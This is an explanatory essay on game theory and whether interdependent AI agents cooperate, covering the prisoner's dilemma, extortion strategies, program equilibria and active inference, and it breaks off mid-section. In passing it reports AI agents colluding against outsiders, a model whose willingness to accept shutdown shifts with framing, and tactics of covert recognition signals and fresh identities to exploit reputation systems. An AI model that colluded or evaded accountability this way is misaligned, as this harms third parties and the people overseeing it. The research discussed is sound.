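# Whether Interdependent AI Agents Come to Cooperate When Defection Pays

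## The question, and the games that test it

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, and AI agents increasingly interact with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, mentions agents that trade million-dollar assets and agents that recommend actions to commanders in battle. In such settings the agents are interdependent, meaning that each one's result depends on the others' actions as well as its own. For example, when two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, how soon each arrives depends on whether the other gives way.

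The question is what interdependent AI agents do when one of them could gain by making the others worse off. They might come to help one another, or at least hold back enough for all of them to keep going. They might also take as much as they can.

Some researchers answer that cooperation follows from interdependence itself. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one of the strongest versions of this view. It calls cooperation a "convergent attractor", a state into which complex adaptive systems tend to fall, and defection "the pathological exception". A more technical version comes from active inference, a theory in which agents act to lower a quantity called free energy. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) envisions a network of such agents, including humans, who share beliefs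 and build a collective intelligence on common narratives and goals.

Game theorists mostly answer that cooperation depends on conditions, such as repeated play. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton used a mathematical model and a computer tournament to show how reciprocity can start and then persist among players with no concern for each other. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested repeated play on language models, along with reputation systems, trusted mediators and contracts. Each of these can make cooperation worthwhile for a player that cares only about its own payoff.

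Another view is that designers have to build cooperation in. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives an example from Harvest, a simulated game in which agents gather apples from a common stock. Agents with altruism and fairness written into their preferences learned slowly, but their collective reward rose throughout training. Two comparison groups learned quickly, but their reward peaked and then fell well below that level, and they left hardly any apples on the map by the end of a game. Tewolde and colleagues see it as a drawback that building in such preferences works only if the people who make or use each agent choose to do it.

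These positions are less separate than they look. Somebody who says that interdependence is enough may mean agents who will need each other again, and that is a claim about a condition for cooperation. If the agents start out with shared goals, the claim is about what a designer built in. So the details of each experiment matter a good deal, as does using terms consistently.

### What counts as cooperation

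Cooperation means taking an action that benefits the other agents when a different action would benefit the agent itself more in that round. A fisher who heads home early so the lake can restock is cooperating. Defection means taking the action that is better for the agent and worse for the others. In a low-stakes example from Hammond and colleagues, an AI assistant defects by reserving a table at every restaurant in town, letting its user decide later, and canceling the rest.

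Unlike cooperation, coordination requires no sacrifice. Drivers coordinate when they all keep to the same side of the road, and none of them would be better off driving on the other. Exploitation is a lasting pattern in which one agent gains because another keeps cooperating without getting cooperation in return. If two coding agents share a repository and one fixes every broken test while the other never fixes any, the second is exploiting the first. Collusion is cooperation among competitors that harms people outside the group, as when rival petrol stations' pricing programs keep prices high and drivers pay more.

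Homeostasis means keeping an internal quantity close to a set level, as when a robot returns to its charger because its battery is low. Some proposals derive care for others from an agent's need to keep itself going, but an agent can meet that need without caring for others. For example, a robot could keep its own battery charged by never leaving the only charger in the building, which would stop other robots from using it.

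Hammond and colleagues use some of these distinctions to classify how groups of agents fail. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. To demonstrate it, they trained one language model on American driving rules, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. Although both models had the goal of letting the vehicle through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

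Conflict, in the report's broad sense, occurs when agents whose objectives differ but overlap reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Wars and overfishing are both examples. In collusion, the agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They make no such prediction about conflict and collusion, which may get worse as agents become more capable, because in both cases the agents' own objectives work against the result people want.

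### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, two researchers, Flood and Dresher, tried out a game of this form in early 1950 by persuading a couple of colleagues to play it one hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences later, for an audience of psychologists. The story is dispensable. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, neither sees the other's choice in advance, and the payoffs are these (mine first, yours second):

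| | You cooperate | You defect |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| I defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention, T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (0).

If you cooperate, I get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If you defect, I get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. I do better by defecting in both cases, so I don't need to guess what you will do or decide whether to trust you. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same reasoning applies to you, so we each end up with 1 when we could have had 3 if we had both cooperated.

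Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If we are both defecting and I alone switch to cooperation, I drop from 1 to 0. If we are both cooperating and I alone switch to defection, I rise from 3 to 5, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome for the players, as it is here, where mutual defection gives each of us 1 and mutual cooperation would give each of us 3.

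If one company owns both players and scores each of them on the pair's total, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, one defection lowers that to 5, and two lower it to 2. I then do better by cooperating whether you cooperate (6 against 5) or defect (5 against 2), so I have no temptation to defect. A team of agents serving one goal therefore can't test whether agents cooperate when defection pays. The agents may divide up labour well, or fail badly as the two drivers did, but none of them gives up anything for another.

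### Two games with weaker temptations

Changing the order of the four payoffs changes what cooperation can prove. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set the prisoner's dilemma beside two relatives, the stag hunt and chicken. The numbers for those two are theirs:

| Game | Order | Both cooperate (R) | I cooperate, you defect (S) | I defect, you cooperate (T) | Both defect (P) |
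|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either may slip away to catch a hare and leave the other with nothing. Each hunter does best by doing what the other does, since the payoff for staying is 4 rather than 3 if the other stays, and the payoff for leaving is 1 rather than 0 if the other leaves. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are therefore both Nash equilibria, and which one the hunters reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these payoffs, an entirely selfish player does better on average by hunting the stag if the partner is more than 50% likely, in the player's estimate, to do the same.

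In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Swerving counts as cooperation. The worst result is that neither swerves, so a selfish driver who expects the other to go straight will swerve, getting 1 instead of 0. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* lists three Nash equilibria for the game. In two, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. In the third, both choose at random, each swerving half the time under the payoffs above.

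According to Leibo and colleagues, players defect out of fear in the stag hunt, out of greed in chicken, and out of both in the prisoner's dilemma. They call all three games social dilemmas. Under a stricter definition, each agent in a social dilemma gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The stag hunt doesn't meet this definition because a player gains nothing by deserting a partner who stays.

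These games provide very different evidence about AI agents. Two agents that hunt the stag together show that they can find the better of two stable outcomes. Selfishness alone can explain an agent that swerves half the time in chicken. Only the prisoner's dilemma gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate in a single round, whatever it believes about the other player.

### A dilemma for a group

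The public goods game extends the same problem to groups. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, illustrate it with a park where people picnic. Everybody enjoys a clean park, but each visitor finds it easier to leave their rubbish behind.

Their version has four players who hold 20 units each. Every player decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, whether or not they paid in. The design follows Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, who write the payoff as a formula. For a player who contributes *g*, it is

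20 − *g* + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together).

Each unit contributed is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the four players, so the contributor gets back 0.4 and loses 0.6, while the group gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each ends with 32. If none contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free-rider keeps 20 and collects 24 from the others' contributions, for a total of 44, while the three contributors get 24 each.

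For players who contribute all or nothing, the possibilities are:

| Others who contribute | I contribute 20 | I contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more by keeping the money than by contributing it. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the Nash equilibrium nobody contributes.

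### Did defection really pay?

When a study reports that agents cooperated, we should first check whether they could have gained by defecting. Sometimes the rules of the game settle this, and small details can matter. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven language-model agents play a public goods game with 20 tokens each. Before each round, the agents chose between two groups, one that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Each group had its own pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns about 0.23 to its giver, and in a group of two it returns 0.8. But an agent alone in its group would get back 1.6 for every token, so it would profit by contributing.

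A simulated world with movement and delayed effects doesn't come with a payoff table, so Leibo and colleagues build one from measurements. They match cooperative and aggressive policies against each other and calculate T, R, P and S from the long-run rewards.

A harder problem is whether the agents care about the payoffs at all. Fehr and Gächter's experiments showed that even people weren't playing only for money. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of participants contributed nothing in the final round. When participants could pay to reduce each other's earnings, average contributions held at between 50 and 95 percent of the endowment, even where players had almost no chance of meeting again. Someone who cared only about money would never have paid to punish a stranger, and participants reported a good deal of anger. The uncertainty is greater with language models. Perrault and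 Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that it isn't clear what such models want, and that researchers often have to rely on the models' willingness to play along with fictional rewards.

### Was concern for others built in?

A designer can remove the temptation to defect without giving agents a common score. Let λ, the other-regarding weight, be the weight an agent's decision score places on the other agent's outcome, with the remaining 1 − λ placed on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any λ over 0.4 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent is in effect playing the game of chicken. An experimenter who sets λ at 0.5 and then observes cooperation has only confirmed what the payoffs and λ already imply.

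Designers can also build in selfishness. Tewolde and colleagues report that recent language models consistently defected in single-round social dilemmas. This is weak evidence against the idea that interdependence is enough to produce cooperation, because the models had instructions to pursue selfish goals and a single round involves about as little interdependence as a game can have.

Language models complicate the question because they have already been trained when the game begins. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately kept goals and norms out of their prompts, and took the cooperation they saw as a sign of an inherent tendency. That may be right, but the tendency could be inherent because developers trained it into the models.

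Perrault and Wilder try to separate the motives by putting models in a fictional environment where each instance must earn credits for its upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. The model picks work packages that pay both itself and another instance. Telling OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 that future partners would see its choices made it more generous with credits, which points to concern for reputation. The researchers also described the other instance as a copy with the same context, calling it the model's "continuation" in some runs and a "fork" in others. GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Since both words described the same thing, self-interested calculation can't easily explain the difference.

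Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued other models' credits as highly as its own in nearly every case, and publicity made little difference. Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly not strategic. They also warn that changes in framing can alter these models' behaviour dramatically, so the method is probably more useful than its specific findings.

### Did cooperation survive an exploiter?

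Two agents can both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma while following different rules. Suppose one always cooperates, and the other cooperates until its partner defects and then defects in every later round. If they play ten rounds with each other, or with copies of themselves, every player scores 30, and an observer could not tell the two kinds apart.

Against a player who always defects, the unconditional cooperator scores 0 and the defector scores 50. The conditional cooperator loses the first round and then stops cooperating, so it scores 9 and the defector scores 14. Constant defection against a conditional cooperator earns less than half of what cooperation would have earned.

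In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) define an agent as robust to exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. They found that GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, was not robust in this sense when run at low thinking effort. Agents that had learned only from their own rewards could exploit it.

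## When self-interested players cooperate: results from game theory

A player following the rule game theorists call grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects once, then never cooperates again. A player can follow this rule without caring about its partner. Whether the partner does better by cooperating depends on how likely the two are to meet again.

### How much future is enough

Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that you and I play another. Game theorists call δ the discount factor, because it can equally stand for how much less a player values a payoff that comes one round later. You follow grim trigger. If I cooperate throughout, I get R in every round, and my expected total is

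R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If I defect now, I get T once. You then defect for good, my best reply is to defect as well, and I get P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a partner who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, cooperation can be sustained if δ, the chance of another round, is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. At that threshold, the game lasts two rounds on average. If δ is 0.9, a player can expect a total of 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting. If δ is 0.3, the totals are about 4.3 from cooperating and 5.4 from defecting.

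The case for cooperating fails if we both know which round is the last. In a game of exactly ten rounds, I could cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, when you can no longer punish me, and score 32 instead of 30. You can work that out too, so we both defect in round ten. Since we will do that whatever happens earlier, neither of us can be punished for defecting in round nine, so we defect then as well. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

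An upper limit on the number of rounds seems to have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who can't make more than one sale a second or live a thousand years, and so can't deal with the same customer more than a trillion times. By backward induction, the two should cheat each other today. But real people play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds.

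The backward induction argument holds only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. A slight doubt can make cooperation worthwhile again. Backward induction is therefore a weak guide to how agents will actually behave, but an experimenter who wants to give cooperation a fair chance should still keep the players from knowing which round is last. Tewolde and colleagues do this by tossing a biased coin after each round to decide whether to play another.

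### The folk theorem

Two grim-trigger players are in a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5. Two players who always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium, whatever δ is, because neither can change the other's behaviour by cooperating.

There are many more equilibria. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. If the players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could secure for itself. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure a payoff of 1 by defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any fraction between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in that fraction of rounds.

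Some of these equilibria favor one player. Suppose I cooperate in every round, while you cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones. I average 1.5 per round and you average 4. If either of us breaks the pattern, we both defect from then on and get 1 each per round. With δ at 0.9, neither of us can gain by deviating, so you can exploit me indefinitely.

Repetition therefore lets selfish players cooperate, but the theorem doesn't imply that they will. Anyone who argues that interdependent agents will cooperate has to explain why they would reach a cooperative equilibrium rather than mutual defection or an equilibrium that favors some agents over others. Researchers have looked for an explanation in tournaments and in models of evolving populations.

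### Tit-for-tat, Pavlov and a single mistake

Grim trigger defects forever after a single defection, so one accident ends cooperation for the rest of the game. Two other rules allow for recovery. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S, so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

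Here is what happens when two players with the same rule have been cooperating and player A defects by accident in round 2 (A's move comes first, C for cooperate and D for defect):

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two Pavlov players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (A's mistake) | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

The tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 per round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end the cycle, and the result may be permanent mutual defection. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the long-run average falls to 2.25, the same as if both players chose by coin toss. The Pavlov players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

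Tit-for-tat can also become more forgiving. A generous version sometimes cooperates after its partner has defected. Molander worked out in 1985 how often it can afford to do so without giving stingier players an advantage. The limit is whichever is smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs that comes to one third. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25%, which doesn't match the formula it quotes.)

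Pavlov has weaknesses of its own. Against a constant defector, it cooperates in every other round, averaging 0.5 while the defector averages 3. It therefore fails the robustness test that Piche and colleagues set for language models, though tit-for-tat passes it. If Pavlov accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and so keeps defecting. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) derives conditions under which two identical active inference agents learn Pavlov.

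### Axelrod's tournaments

To find out which rule does best against a variety of opponents, Robert Axelrod invited experts, mostly game theorists, to submit computer programs to the tournament described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He received fourteen and added one that moved at random. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 moves. According to Tesfatsion (2003), in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*, Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won.

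Axelrod then published the results and invited new entries. He got 62, from people who knew what had won and could try to beat it, but tit-for-tat won again. It had the most total points because it got so many opponents to cooperate. It can't outscore an opponent in a single match, since it defects only in reply to a defection.

Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily work out what it is doing. He also recalculated the results as if particular types of opponent had been five times as common, and tit-for-tat came first in all but one of these hypothetical tournaments.

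Tit-for-tat has done less well in later tournaments. In 2005, it came fourteenth out of fifty in the closest replication of Axelrod's design among a set of anniversary contests. The top two programs were far more complicated. One spent six rounds identifying its opponent and then played what its author thought was the best reply. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about a reconstruction of Axelrod's second tournament, describes a much larger contest among every available strategy. The best of Axelrod's original entries came sixteenth, and almost all of the fifteen above it were products of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In a study of 195 strategies, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, the winners were still nice and reciprocal, but also clever, adaptable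 and slightly envious.

No rule can be best against every opponent. Constant defection earns the most if the other players ignore earlier moves, and unconditional cooperation does well if they all follow grim trigger. The tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity can earn a selfish player more than defection against a mix of rules. They are weaker evidence about what agents would do on their own, because people wrote most of the rules.

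### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found that one player can force an unfair division of the gains on the other. They studied rules that depend only on the previous round. Each rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

A player's surplus is the amount by which its payoff exceeds P, the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1 here. An extortioner with factor 3 ensures that its average surplus is three times its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. After each round, it subtracts three times its opponent's surplus in that round from its own and divides the difference by 26. It then adds 1 if it cooperated in that round, or 0 if it defected. The result is its probability of cooperating in the next round.

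| Last round | Its surplus − 3 × yours | Chance that it cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| It cooperated, you defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| It defected, you cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson used determinants to prove that this works, but Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a more elementary proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. The number in the middle column, divided by 26, is the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average to zero, since the probability of cooperating can't go above 1 or below 0. So the middle column averages zero too, which means the extortioner's average surplus is three times yours.

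If you always cooperate, the extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26. In the long run it cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and you average (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Your surplus is 10/11 and the extortioner's is 30/11.

You can score at most 1.91 against this extortionate partner, compared with 3 against one who cooperated fairly. If you always defect, you both get 1. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory wouldn't help you. With a factor of 1, the same method can produce tit-for-tat, which keeps the two players' scores equal. As the factor grows, your best score falls towards the 1 you would get by always defecting, so you have less reason to cooperate.

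Press and Dyson tested an extortioner with factor 5 against a victim that learned by adjusting its rule in small steps, each of which raised its own score. In every run, the victim ended up at the best score available to it, about 1.59, while the extortioner got 3.94. A learner that attends only to its own score thus learns to give in. A victim that understands what is going on has one other option. It can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will back down, but this can't work if the extortioner's rule is fixed.

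People sometimes give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which human volunteers played against computer programs. When the game was long and the volunteers knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

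### What lasts in a population

Extortion becomes less profitable as it spreads, because extortioners meet each other more often. Two extortioners can each get three times the other's surplus only if both surpluses are zero, so each gets a payoff of 1. Adami and Hintze (2012) made this point soon after Press and Dyson's paper appeared, in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*.

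With the payoffs above, a lone extortioner among unconditional cooperators gets 3.73, while the cooperators get 3 from each other, so extortion spreads. Extortioners don't take over completely, because they get only 1 from each other and a lone cooperator among them gets 1.91. The two types balance when four players in nine are extortioners. Constant defectors would do better than either type in that mixture, so it wouldn't last if any appeared.

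Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try a new rule. Extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. A population of constant defectors can drift towards extortion because both rules earn the same there. Once defectors are rare, Pavlov takes over. Extortion survived only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer under the parameters they used, where a player's payoff relative to its neighbours' matters more than its absolute payoff.

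An important exception arises when the players come from two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then don't have to face each other. If one population adapts more slowly than the other, it can come to extort the faster one. In one simulation, the slower side took more than 90% of the surplus on average. AI agents that keep learning from experience could be extorted in this way by a program that never changes.

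Generosity does better than extortion within a single population. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) identified rules that forgive defectors. In all but the smallest populations, these rules resist replacement by other rules and can displace any uncooperative rule of the Press and Dyson type.

It is harder to say how far evolution favours cooperation in general. Nowak and Sigmund started with players who moved at random, allowed for mistakes, and introduced random new rules along the way. After ten million generations, 90% of their runs had settled into steady cooperation, mostly under rules close to Pavlov. Yet in their earlier simulations, where players could respond only to the partner's last move, most runs ended in constant defection unless a rule very close to tit-for-tat was present at the start. When Linster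 simulated players who never made mistakes, grim trigger was generally the most common rule.

A theorem by Bendor and Swistak also favours cooperation. When the future matters enough, populations can be stable at any level of cooperation, much as in the folk theorem, but they differ in how large a group of invaders they can withstand. None can resist a group as large as itself, and the strategies that come closest to that limit cooperate in all but a finite number of rounds. This is a reason to expect cooperation, once established, to last longer than defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the result doesn't carry over to players who make mistakes, and a series of small invasions could still wear a population down.

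### Nowak's five rules

Repeated play is only one way for cooperation to evolve. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, compares five, using a simplified prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player a larger benefit *b*. With nothing else added, defectors always do better than cooperators in the same population, and the cooperators die out. Each mechanism can reverse this if *b* is large enough compared with *c*:

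| Mechanism | Condition | If *b* is three times *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: players help relatives | *r* > *c/b*, where *r* is the probability of sharing a gene | *r* above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity: the same two players meet again | *w* > *c/b*, where *w* is the probability of another round | *w* above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity: players help those with a good reputation | *q* > *c/b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the other's reputation | *q* above 1/3 |
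| Network reciprocity: players interact only with neighbours | *b/c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours | fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection: groups compete with each other | *b/c* > 1 + *n/m*, for *m* groups of at most *n* members | *n* less than twice *m* |

The rule for direct reciprocity is the earlier discount-factor condition. In this game *T* = *b*, *R* = *b* − *c* and *P* = 0, so (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = *c*/*b*. The network rule reflects that cooperators in a cluster mostly help one another. The group rule holds when selection is weak and groups rarely split.

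For direct and indirect reciprocity, these conditions let cooperation survive once it is common, but getting it started is harder. If *b* is three times *c*, a population of tit-for-tat players can keep out constant defectors when *w* is above 1/3. By Nowak's formulas, *w* must be above 0.6 for a single tit-for-tat player to have a better than random chance of taking over a population of defectors. Between those values, whether a population cooperates depends largely on its starting mix of strategies.

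### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents, unlike people, can also base their moves on each other's code. Suppose we each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. Mine cooperates if your program is identical to it and defects otherwise. We both get 3 if you submit the same program, and you get at most 1 if you submit any other. Neither of us can gain by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though we play only once. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

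Checking for an exact match is fragile, since a stray comment in the code would lead to defection. A more flexible program could try to predict what the other program will do, but if both do this, they may loop forever and never move. The philosopher Peter Danielson built programs that approximate two flexible rules and can still play against their own copies. The first cooperates if the other program would cooperate in return, and otherwise defects. The second, which he called reciprocal cooperation, cooperates only if the other program would defect against a defector. It cooperates with its own kind but exploits unconditional cooperators, so readable code can also make exploitation easier.

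Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for this setting. Two programs that ignore each other's code and defect are in equilibrium too, so transparency lets selfish agents achieve more outcomes but doesn't determine which one they will reach. Transparency also works only if the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Even then, another agent learns little about what a large language model will do by reading its billions of numerical weights.

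### Copies, records and new identities

AI agents could meet some of these conditions more easily than people, because developers can run thousands of copies of one program. If we treat copies as relatives with *r* equal to 1, and if programs with higher payoffs get copied more, then under Nowak's first rule selection favours cooperation whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The second assumption matters because being copies does not itself change the payoffs, and two copies that work for rival companies have different payoffs.

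Some philosophers argue that similarity alone is reason enough to cooperate. If you are so like me that you will almost certainly choose as I do, my real options are that we both get 3 or both get 1, so I should cooperate. The argument is controversial because my choice doesn't cause yours.

Copies also need to recognise each other, and relying on a signal is risky. In an evolutionary model by the economist Arthur Robson, players who give a secret handshake and cooperate only with those who return it can take over a population of defectors, but then a mutant appears that gives the handshake and defects. Adami and Hintze similarly expect that extortioners who identify one another by a tag and cooperate among themselves would keep their advantage only until other players evolved a way to counter it. Matching code would be much harder to fake than a handshake.

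Long records also help sustain cooperation. People forget, and gossip reaches only some of them, whereas software can log every interaction and share the log easily. If every agent could look up every other agent's history, *q* would be 1. Good records could also help sustain cooperation among agents that rarely meet the same partner twice. This matters because Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition increased cooperation between language models much less when their partners varied.

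But a record is only useful if it stays attached to the agent that earned it, and a program can open a new account with almost no effort or expense. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both cooperate with strangers, so an agent that defects and returns under a new name each round can collect 5 every time from players who would have given it 3 for cooperating. Charging at least 2 for each new identity would remove the gain. Players could instead treat all newcomers with suspicion, but that would also penalize the honest ones.

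One owner can also run many agents that look independent. At the 2004 anniversary tournament, a team from the University of Southampton submitted more than half of the 223 accepted programs. Its programs recognised each other by an opening sequence of moves. Most of them then let a chosen few exploit them and defected against everyone else, and one of the chosen few won. For 2005 the organisers added a contest limited to one entry per author, but two members of a rival team considered this limit difficult or impossible to enforce.

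## The free-energy argument that interdependent agents become cooperative

Repeated play, reputation and readable code all allow selfish agents to cooperate, but none of them rules out mutual defection. Supporters of the free-energy argument make a stronger claim, that agents who depend on one another will drift towards shared beliefs, shared goals and cooperation. They base this on what an agent must do to keep existing. If they are right, interdependent agents will tend to move away from the bad equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

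The argument draws on the free-energy principle and active inference. The free-energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is a mathematical description of things that persist. Active inference applies the principle to perception, learning and action. *As One and Many* (2024), a study of how individual agents combine into groups, points out that researchers can also use active inference as a model of behaviour without accepting the principle.

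### Surprise and variational free energy

An active-inference agent has a generative model, a set of probabilities describing how hidden facts produce what the agent observes. Suppose a warehouse robot shares its aisles with another robot that may be helpful or unhelpful. Helpful robots give way 90% of the time and unhelpful ones 20%. The first robot considers the two types equally likely, and then sees the other robot give way.

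Under the robot's model, the probability of that observation was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, here −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other robot is helpful is now 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

Exact calculations like this become impractical when there are many hidden facts, so the agent works with an approximate belief and tries to improve it. Variational free energy measures how badly that belief explains the observation. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, write it as a divergence minus the log of the evidence:

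F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

Here *s* is the hidden state, *o* is the observation and *q* is the agent's belief. The divergence *D* is zero if the belief matches the one given by Bayes' rule, and positive otherwise. The evidence, p(o), is the probability of the observation under the model, so the last term is the surprise.

If our robot keeps its 50–50 belief, the divergence is 0.26 and F is 0.86. If it changes its belief to 0.82, the divergence falls to zero and F falls to 0.60. That is the surprise, and F can't go below it. To lower F further in future, the robot has to act so that its observations are less surprising.

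The term "free energy" comes from physics, where it means the most work that a system can do under certain conditions. But variational free energy isn't an amount of energy, so a robot with very low variational free energy may still use a lot of electricity. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, explain that the two quantities share a mathematical form, an energy-like term combined with an entropy, but have quite different motivations.

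### Expected free energy and the preference prior

An agent choosing what to do hasn't yet seen the results, so it needs a forward-looking score, the expected free energy G. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, give several versions of the formula. Leaving out a correction for imperfect inference, one of them is

G(action) = −(expected log-preference for the outcome) − (expected information gain).

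Lower scores are better. An agent therefore favours actions that bring preferred outcomes and actions that give it information, such as switching on the light in a dark room. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(−γG), where G is the action's score and γ is the precision of action selection. The agent chooses at random when γ is zero and nearly always takes the action with the lowest score when γ is large.

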